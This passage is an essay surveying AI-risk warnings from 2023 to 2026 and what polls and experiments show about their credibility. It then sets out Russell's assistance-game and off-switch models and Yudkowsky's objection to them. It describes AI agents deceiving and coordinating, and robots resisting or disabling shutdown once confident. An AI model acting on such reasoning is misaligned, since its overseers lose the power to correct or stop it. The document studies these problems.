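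About a week later the British government announced an international summit on AI safety, and in November 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park and acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The timing suggests the statement helped, though the government was already moving in that direction. It had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, before Hinton resigned. The effect in the United States is harder to find. At a panel in April 2026, the Montreal researcher David Krueger complained that three years of warnings had produced little government response, and Sanders claimed that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. Sanders was exaggerating, since most senators had attended a meeting on AI in 2023, but he was right that no major law had followed.

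The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in October 2025. Its superintelligence statement called for a ban on developing AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump. The signers did not specify who would decide when scientists agreed, and no company stopped work. The idea's influence is easier to trace in Congress. KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes a rally in Washington, organised by the institute on the day before Hinton's briefing, at which Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and Bannon spoke straight after him. The institute's organisers probably did more to create that alliance than the scientists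 did by signing. The bill looked unlikely to pass because House Speaker Mike Johnson had just told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States.

The next warning on this scale came in July 2026, when about 1,200 employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that they were asking for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, which allowed people who disagreed about the danger to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

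One of those employees, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, then joined Hinton and Bengio as an author of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do that research even faster. Anthropic had reported that in August AI completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A few thousand people now do frontier research, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more because developers can copy AI systems.

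How much faster research would go depends on how its speed scales with the number of researchers. Suppose the workforce grows a thousandfold and speed rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, because they duplicate each other's work and compete for computers. Progress would be about 32 times as fast, and a year's advances would take less than two weeks. If speed rose only with the fourth root, the same advances would take about two months. If chips or long training runs limited progress, extra researchers might hardly help. Chan and colleagues concede such limits, and Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they consider an explosion far from certain.

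The paper's signatories ask governments to find out how much AI research is already automated, for instance by placing auditors inside AI companies. They also want emergency plans for the effects of an intelligence explosion and ways to constrain one, such as a speed limit on capabilities and the option of shutting down dangerous experiments. Remarkably, the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so they haven't committed their employers to anything. Most of the measures are given as examples, and a signatory doesn't necessarily favour every one.

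Two weeks later Hinton and Bengio signed another letter. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that the letter also calls on companies to disclose AI breaches. Disclosure is a smaller demand than a ban, and people can easily see whether a company has complied.

### Advising governments

The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. A team of writers drafts the chapters from published research. Outside specialists review the drafts, and so does a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The writers then revise the drafts, and the chair and lead writers have the final say. Governments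 don't approve the text line by line, as they do with the summaries of the UN's climate panel, so no single country can strike out a finding.

The writers want experts with very different views to accept their account, so they set out what researchers have found, how strong the evidence is and where experts disagree, but don't recommend policies. They also can't settle a question that divides the experts, such as how likely people are to lose control of AI, so on that point a minister learns mainly that opinions vary. This is accurate and useful to a government that has heard only from campaigners or only from companies, but less useful to someone who has to decide whether to stop a training run.

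Slowness is another weakness. The break-in at Hugging Face made the February 2026 edition outdated within five months. Bengio's team has published shorter updates between editions since October 2025, but a review by a hundred experts will always lag behind a field in which models improve every few months.

Bengio, who chairs the report, also says things under his own name that he couldn't put in it. He signed the call to ban superintelligence four months before the release of the 2026 edition, which contains no recommendations. An official who dislikes the ban can hold his signature against the report, and the best defence is that many contributors don't share his opinions.

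Bengio's blog shows what up-to-date technical knowledge adds to a warning. In September 2026, he tried to explain the summer's incidents to the public in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* by describing how developers train the models. Models learn from text written by people pursuing goals, so they pick up patterns of goal-seeking along with the language. If later training rewards human approval, flattering or deceiving people may earn the reward too. Bengio also uses the argument from subgoals, and adds that agents with overlapping goals gain from communicating. He presents these explanations as hypotheses and expects such behaviour to become more severe unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. His explanations are more informative than an analogy with toddlers because other researchers can test them. They also support the case for the kind of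 AI that his own laboratory is building, so readers have some reason to want a second opinion.

Later that month Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on the incidents. In his October letter to laboratory staff, he compares the occasion with 1946, when the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control and the plan collapsed within a year. He also writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". A panel of a hundred experts would probably not have approved that sentence, since read literally it would rule out much existing technology.

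Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also addressed the Council, and Bengio found their speeches very similar to his. A founder of the field being frightened was news in 2023. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the companies were giving similar warnings while continuing to build AI, so another warning could add little.

### Should safety researchers leave the laboratories?

On 8 October Bengio wrote a letter to the researchers he had trained and to those who had learned from his work, and told those who truly prioritise safety to leave the frontier developers. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He doesn't expect adequate regulation in time. His nonprofit laboratory, LawZero, has new government money but lacks time and people.

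A month earlier Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, had left Anthropic and accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". In a post quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he wrote that his colleagues understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Bengio replies to this reasoning that no company or country is ready to build such a system safely. If he is right, winning the race protects nobody, because a system its makers can't control is dangerous whoever they are. Someone who thinks Anthropic has even a modestly better chance than its rivals of building it safely can still reject that conclusion.

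Bengio concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. They can also put pressure on their managers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July statement by their own staff, whereas no leading laboratory did what the pause letter asked. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), some employees urged executives in September to pause development until it had proper safeguards, and Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in November 2023 after the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within days. That dispute was about who should run the company, but it showed how much power employees have when they threaten to leave together, which they can do only while they still work there.

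The same reporting suggests that employees who leave and those who stay can reinforce each other's efforts. Coxon's resignation set off discussions at OpenAI, Meta and Google as well as at Anthropic, where one employee wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". His exit had this effect partly because many people who agreed with him still worked at these companies and could act on it. If they had all resigned too, the companies would have been left with the staff who worried least.

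The effect of a resignation therefore depends on the person's job. When someone like Coxon resigns, the company loses a researcher who was making its models more capable, but when a safety researcher resigns, it may release the next model with less scrutiny. Bengio makes his appeal to people who put safety first, and many of them probably work on safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and admits that the company has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. He has stayed, and says that Anthropic is trying its best. It isn't obvious that his leaving would reduce the danger.

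Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to underinvest in safety because they would lose too much by falling behind. An evaluator doesn't have to release a model, and Benton knows from experience what a safety team can miss. But he will have less access than before unless the companies grant it or a government requires them to.

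## How eminence affects whether warnings are believed

The clearest experiment on scientific fame, which was not about AI, found that peer reviewers were much more lenient toward a Nobel laureate. The evidence about AI warnings is weaker because the polls, debates and surveys seldom change who gives a warning while keeping its content the same.

### One paper under two names

Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at his university. They submitted it to a journal, whose editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports that some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name. No draft had been posted online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

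| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (42 citations) | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith (54,000 citations) | 102 | 23% | 59% |

These reviewers had all accepted an invitation that named no author, so fame could not affect who took part. In two other groups, the invitation named either Smith or Inoua as the author. Of the researchers who replied, 39% agreed to review when it named Smith and 29% when it named Inoua.

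Reviewers who saw Smith's name even rated the figures and tables more highly. Huber and colleagues attributed this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to everything connected with them. Highly cited reviewers were just as susceptible. Giving weight to the name wasn't necessarily foolish, since a laureate's papers may well be better on average, but the reviewers could judge the paper itself, so the name should have added little. The study tested one paper in one field, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

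If AI researchers behave similarly, a warm reception for a safety proposal by Bengio or Russell is weaker evidence of its quality than the same reception for a graduate student's. The large machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but many safety proposals first circulate as preprints, essays or books that show who wrote them. The experiment also suggests that researchers may have dismissed good ideas because unknown people proposed them. Senior entrants may contribute partly by getting a fair hearing for arguments that others had already made.

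Fame seems to help at the top of science too. According to *Effects of homophily and academic reputation*, candidates for a Nobel prize did far better if a former laureate had nominated them early. But laureates may be good at spotting winners, and the historical records can't rule that out the way an experiment could.

### The public

In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio had signed in May. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% did. Pollsters couldn't have tested the sentence before it was published, so the figure has no baseline. It shows that voters readily accepted the claim, but not that the signatures persuaded them. When Harvard's undergraduate association put the same sentence to 273 students in 2024, only about 40%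 agreed.

Later pollsters used other questions, and two of their polls differ too much to show whether fear of AI rose or fell. In October 2025 YouGov found that 53% of 1,770 American adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts. In September 2026 Public First asked 2,064 adults about the size of the risk. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. All three groups add up to 63%, ten points above YouGov's figure, but the first two add up to only 37%, 16 points below it.

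Even a real increase in September would be hard to attribute to the senior scientists. Public First did its fieldwork from 13 to 15 September, the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger's public warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) traces that week's alarm to these two employees. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that well-known researchers such as Paul Christiano backed them up afterwards. Few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon, but he had worked on the models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and evidently people will listen to someone with inside knowledge who isn't famous.

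The public may not have needed much persuading. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. People can also agree with a pollster without giving anything up. In the YouGov survey of October 2025, 85% of people who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful.

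### Two live audiences

On 22 June 2023 Bengio and Tegmark argued in Toronto that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and that share fell slightly afterwards. The organiser, Munk Debates (2023), reported that 3% of the audience changed their opinions, while the blog Global Nerdy reported a 4% gain for LeCun and Mitchell.

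The audience's shift toward LeCun and Mitchell is poor evidence that they had the better arguments. Bengio and Tegmark started with about two-thirds of the audience, so twice as many people could leave their side as could join it. If one person in ten on each side had switched, Bengio and Tegmark would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, a net loss of 3.4. Most of the audience still agreed with them at the end. The debate is also a poor test of whether fame persuades people, because LeCun and Bengio shared a Turing Award and were on opposite sides.

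Nate Soares had more success persuading an audience at Harvard in March 2026. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that grew out of Yudkowsky's work, and has no scientific reputation comparable to Bengio's. He spoke for 13 minutes and then answered questions from the audience and from a moderator, who raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

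Soares co-wrote the study, his audience had chosen to hear him, and there was no comparison group. He also had no opponent, which may have helped him more than a Turing Award would have. Still, the event suggests that a speaker doesn't need to be an eminent scientist to sway newcomers, at least for an evening.

### Policymakers

The evidence is limited to what politicians say and whom they invite, because senators aren't randomly assigned to hear from a Nobel laureate. Senators who cite Hinton's prize or his estimate of the risk evidently expect his name to impress their colleagues, but this doesn't show that it changed their own minds. Sanders and the Republican John Kennedy were already pushing for action when they heard him in September. It would be much better evidence if a lawmaker who had opposed regulation changed sides after such a meeting and gave the scientist's argument as the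 reason.

The risk estimates that politicians quote also vary between sources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives about 50%. Such lists often mix different periods and different definitions of catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* also gives LeCun's estimate as 0%, so a senator who doesn't want to act can cite an eminent scientist too. Fame probably helps most with politicians who are already sympathetic but fear ridicule.

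### AI researchers

The longest record of researchers' opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading machine learning conferences since 2016. In the first survey, researchers read an excerpt in which Stuart Russell argued that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 70% thought the problem he described was at least moderately important, but 63% thought it was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field. Bengio had much the same reaction to Russell's book a few years later. No comparison group read the excerpt under another name, so it is unclear whether Russell's reputation made it more persuasive.

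| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of an outcome like human extinction | Want more safety research | Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better than people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 47% | 2061 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 70% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% | 2042 |

In 2016 the researchers estimated how likely advanced AI was to have each of five long-run effects. The median for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and it was the same in 2023. That year AI Impacts also asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts repeated this second question in December 2024 but published the answers only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak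 a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that their median was 10% and their mean 18.3%.

The doubling of the median suggests a bigger change in opinion than there was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until half of them say 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the wording. In 2024 the figure was 51% across three versions of the question. A small group raising their answers to 10% or more could have doubled the median, and the mean rose by only two points.

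The 2023 survey suggests that Hinton and Bengio did not quickly change their colleagues' view of the danger. AI Impacts ran the survey about five months after Hinton left Google and the extinction statement came out. Researchers had clearly noticed the new chatbots, because their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task had moved 13 years closer since 2022, after moving by only one year in the previous six. Yet their median estimate of the chance of disaster was the same as in 2016. That estimate rose later, after Hinton's Nobel Prize, but also after another year of more capable models.

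Support for safety research grew before Hinton and Bengio spoke up, so they can't have caused that increase. It was 47% in 2016 and 68% in a survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Decoder gives 70% for 2023, and the latest figure is 72%. The 2021 publication described AI safety broadly enough to include making systems more reliable and trustworthy, so some of the rise from 47% to 68% may come from the wording. Russell and Tegmark might have contributed to the early increase, but so might rapid progress in AI and everyone else writing about the subject.

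Only about a tenth of the people invited to the 2024 survey answered, and AI Impacts thinks the results probably under-represent staff at frontier developers. Of those who answered, 34% would have felt most optimistic with faster progress and 34% with slower progress. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, the apparent rise from 34% could easily reflect no change in opinion.

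*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the closest thing to a test of whether it matters who gives the warning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: an excerpt from Russell, an old essay by the technologist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

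Participants found Russell the most convincing, but none of the readings changed their views by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The texts also differed in argument and style, and Russell may have scored well because his text was the best argued.

In 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts and found that they preferred technical material, usually written by other machine learning researchers. This suggests that AI researchers would be more receptive to warnings from Hinton and Bengio, who come from their own field, than to warnings from an equally distinguished physicist.

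### Famous for something else

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack expertise. Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI are a clear example, since his expertise was in black holes and the early universe. Tegmark was in a similar position in 2014 but has since done research on machine learning. Publicity for *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, held in Toronto in 2023, called him a "renowned cosmologist and global leader in machine learning research", and an audience can't easily tell which of those reputations it is trusting.

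Hinton and Bengio are within their expertise when they discuss how neural networks learn, but they come closer to leaving it when they predict what goals a superhuman system would pursue or what governments could do about it. Field found that 63% of the experts he surveyed had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument from subgoals that Hinton relies on, so a distinguished career in machine learning evidently doesn't require knowing it.

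People who knew the safety literature were also more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. But worry could also lead people to read it, and Field had recruited several safety researchers through a fellowship for people in that field. These researchers knew somewhat less than the others about the harder parts of machine learning.

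Almost everyone who discusses catastrophic AI risk has to go outside their own expertise, because the subject draws on machine learning, computer security, economics and politics, and nobody is an expert in all of them. Whether a scientist's expertise is relevant therefore depends on the field behind each particular claim. Background matters less when other people can check the claim, as they can with a physicist's proof about software. A forecast of when machines will overtake people is much harder to check, and Grace and colleagues warn that even AI researchers have no special training in forecasting.

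### Motives and side effects

Another common objection is that warnings are advertising, since a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that it is extremely powerful. This is a good reason to be wary of executives, and some employees agree that it applies to them too. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told an interviewer that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

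The objection that warnings about AI are mainly a sales technique fits Hinton and Bengio badly, since neither has a chatbot to sell, though Bengio does have a laboratory to promote. If the objection were right, worry should be rare among people with nothing to sell. But half of the researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable outcome, and the sample probably underrepresented people from AI companies.

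Talk of extinction doesn't seem to have distracted researchers from harm that AI is already doing, although critics also say it is a distraction. In the same survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

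Experts can also take both kinds of danger seriously at once. In late 2025, 272 of them rated 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even assuming practical countermeasures, they gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, a threshold far below extinction. But a legislature has time for only a few bills, so the objection is more plausible as a claim about Hinton's hour with the senators than about anyone's opinions, and surveys of concern can't settle it.

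Finally, scientists who campaign may lose the trust that made people listen to them. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 by showing Americans a statement from a climate scientist. Participants found him about as credible when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants as when he only gave information, and less credible only when he called for more nuclear power plants. The policy he supported seems to have mattered more than whether he campaigned, though the experiment involved a single statement about climate, not years of public argument about AI.

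By that reasoning, calling for a slowdown should do little harm to Hinton and Bengio's credibility with the American public. In the September 2026 poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. The risk is greater on the political right, where 40% wanted it to continue, and perhaps greatest among AI researchers. In the latest AI Impacts survey to ask them, as many researchers wanted faster progress as wanted slower.

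## Stuart Russell and machines that are uncertain about human preferences

Stuart Russell thinks AI researchers have been solving the wrong problem. They give a machine an objective and make the machine as good as possible at achieving it, so a mistake in the objective does more damage as the machine improves. He wants machines that try to satisfy people's preferences without being sure what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to ask questions, accept corrections and let people switch it off. Russell and his colleagues expressed this idea mathematically, which let critics, and later Russell, work out when it fails.

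### From the textbook to a research centre

Russell and Peter Norvig asked in their 1994 textbook what would happen if AI succeeded. According to his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell first took the question to the public in November 2013, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He named five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including extinction and a visit from aliens, and chose the arrival of superintelligent AI.

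The following spring he wrote a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They warned that creating AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. The open letter on robust and beneficial AI followed in January 2015.

By then Russell also had a research problem to offer: inverse reinforcement learning, which he had helped to invent in the late 1990s. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. If a machine could infer people's preferences from their behaviour, perhaps nobody would have to write those preferences down.

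In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley to work on this. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes its purpose as training AI systems to understand what a person really wants, rather than rely only on their initial programming. The seven co-investigators named by TerraSwarm (2016), a research project that included one of them, all held posts at Berkeley, Cornell or the University of Michigan. Few people in AI safety at the time could have recruited seven established professors. CHAI's main funder, Open Philanthropy (2016), now called Coefficient Giving, hoped that an academic centre would help to establish AI safety as a research field.

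### What is wrong with a fixed objective

Russell uses the term "standard model" for the usual approach, in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives, and people have to supply the right ones. In a November 2014 comment on the website Edge, he explained that this goes wrong because a system whose objective depends on only some of the things it controls will often push the others to extreme values. The robot in his example, which cooks the cat to feed the children, has the same fault.

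His textbook has another example. A vacuum robot earns a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want, so the diagnosis wasn't new. Russell's contribution was to argue that researchers should give up fixed objectives altogether, and *Human Compatible* offers three principles to replace them:

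1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Behaviour here includes what people say and whether they reach for an off switch. Russell could present this view in a textbook he co-wrote, which few critics of a field can do. In the fourth edition, published in 2020, he and Norvig tell students that the standard model is inadequate.

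### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a formal definition two months before CHAI opened. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Russell was one of his three co-authors. Researchers now usually call their model an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and consists of:

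- a set of possible states of the world, *s*;
- a set of actions for the human, *a*<sub>H</sub>, and another for the robot, *a*<sub>R</sub>;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set of possible human preferences, θ, and a reward R(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ) that depends on them;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
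- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

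Because the robot shares the human's reward, it gets nothing extra for praise or for correctly guessing θ. It learns θ only because knowing it helps raise the human's reward. Deceiving people can increase the reward of a chatbot trained on human approval, but it would not help this robot, whose reward depends on the human's real preferences. The definition also avoids an odd result of plain inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning might conclude that it should want coffee itself.

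People also have a reason to teach in this game. In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot with no prior knowledge of her tastes would then conclude that she probably much prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she has little preference and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. A robot that expects people simply to do what is best at each moment will therefore misread someone who is trying to teach it.

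Alan Fern and colleagues had already studied computer assistants that infer a user's hidden goal. They treated the user as part of the environment, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated her as a second player who chooses her actions with the robot in mind. Russell's group also connected the existing problem of how to help someone whose goal is unknown with the control of advanced AI.

### The off-switch game

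Staying switched on is a useful subgoal for a machine with almost any fixed objective. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *Human Compatible* he calls the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems".

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed the simplest case. A robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

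Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who never errs, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −20. Deferring is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the robot does best by keeping the off switch working and letting her decide.

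Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 8(1 − *e*), and allows a bad one with probability *e*, which contributes −4*e*. Deferring is then worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing her.

A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring. If it knows that the action is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting and at most 10 by deferring, since deferring yields 10(1 − *e*). If it knows that the action is worth −20, it should switch itself off and get 0, because deferring yields −20*e*. If the human never made errors, deferring would do no harm in either case, but the robot would still have no reason to keep the switch working.

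Uncertainty alone isn't enough to make the robot defer either. Suppose it believes that the human presses the switch at random, letting the action go ahead with probability *p* regardless of the action's value. Deferring then earns 4*p* on average, which is less than the 4 it gets by acting. To defer, the robot must also believe that the human's choice carries information about what she wants.

The incentive also shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability that the action is good changes.

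| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an error-free human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

At 99% confidence, the robot defers only to someone who is right at least 98 times out of 100. People would sometimes want it not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. They assumed that people err less often when more is at stake, which is more favourable to human judgement than assuming a constant error rate, but a confident robot can still choose to act rather than defer.

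An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot that is less confident than the evidence warrants keeps asking for guidance it doesn't need, and in the model it becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The safety of the design therefore depends on how well the robot's confidence matches the evidence.

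### Learning what people want and then ignoring them

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection is that the machine's uncertainty runs out. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a website he helped to create, describes a robot that isn't sure which of three sets of preferences is right. When people move to switch it off, it can take this as evidence that its current guess is wrong and let them. Or it can prevent the shutdown, keep studying people until it has learned all it can, and act on the result. Once it has "fully updated", it has no more reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

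The off-switch example shows how this could happen. Suppose the robot can disable the switch, find out the action's true value in some other way, and then decide whether to act. Finding out lowers the plan's value by 0.5. The robot will act only if the action is good, so the plan is worth 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. Deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 6.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their model and that a robot with other sources might disable it.

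Russell answered Yudkowsky in comments published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He said that a robot could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had initially given the true human preferences a probability of zero. Otherwise, the evidence would lead it toward the truth, and it would be cautious and ask permission along the way. He also pointed out that continuing to observe people is an action, so the robot should ask first if observing might do harm, and otherwise there is nothing to worry about.

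Yudkowsky replied that a robot stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and it may still be wrong at that point. He expects any rule people can currently write for inferring human preferences to produce conclusions far from the real ones. A perfect rule would produce a machine that does what people want, but people still couldn't switch it off. If the designers had left out a line of code, the machine would not let them add it.

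Russell thinks a small error in the machine's final model of human preferences would be tolerable. If acting on that model gave people 99.9% of the benefit they could have had, they would still be far better off than without the machine. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the error to be that small. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded that the two men disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct.

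Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the off switch. If the machine's assumptions are right, it will resist shutdown only when the human is making a mistake, so the resistance does little harm. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got something wrong, and in that case the theorem no longer applies. This objection does not refute Russell's case for building machines that learn preferences. He compared the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can guess the answer, but people can write an algorithm that finds it and prove that the algorithm is correct. However, nobody has a way to check a machine's final account of what people want that is similar to checking a square root by multiplication, which is easy.

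### When the designers make a mistake

Ryan Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a small mistake can be enough to cause failure. He considers a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. A human knows the risky action's value and gives the robot orders. In 90% of cases, the robot has the correct formula for her reward. In the other 10%, a programmer has used a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

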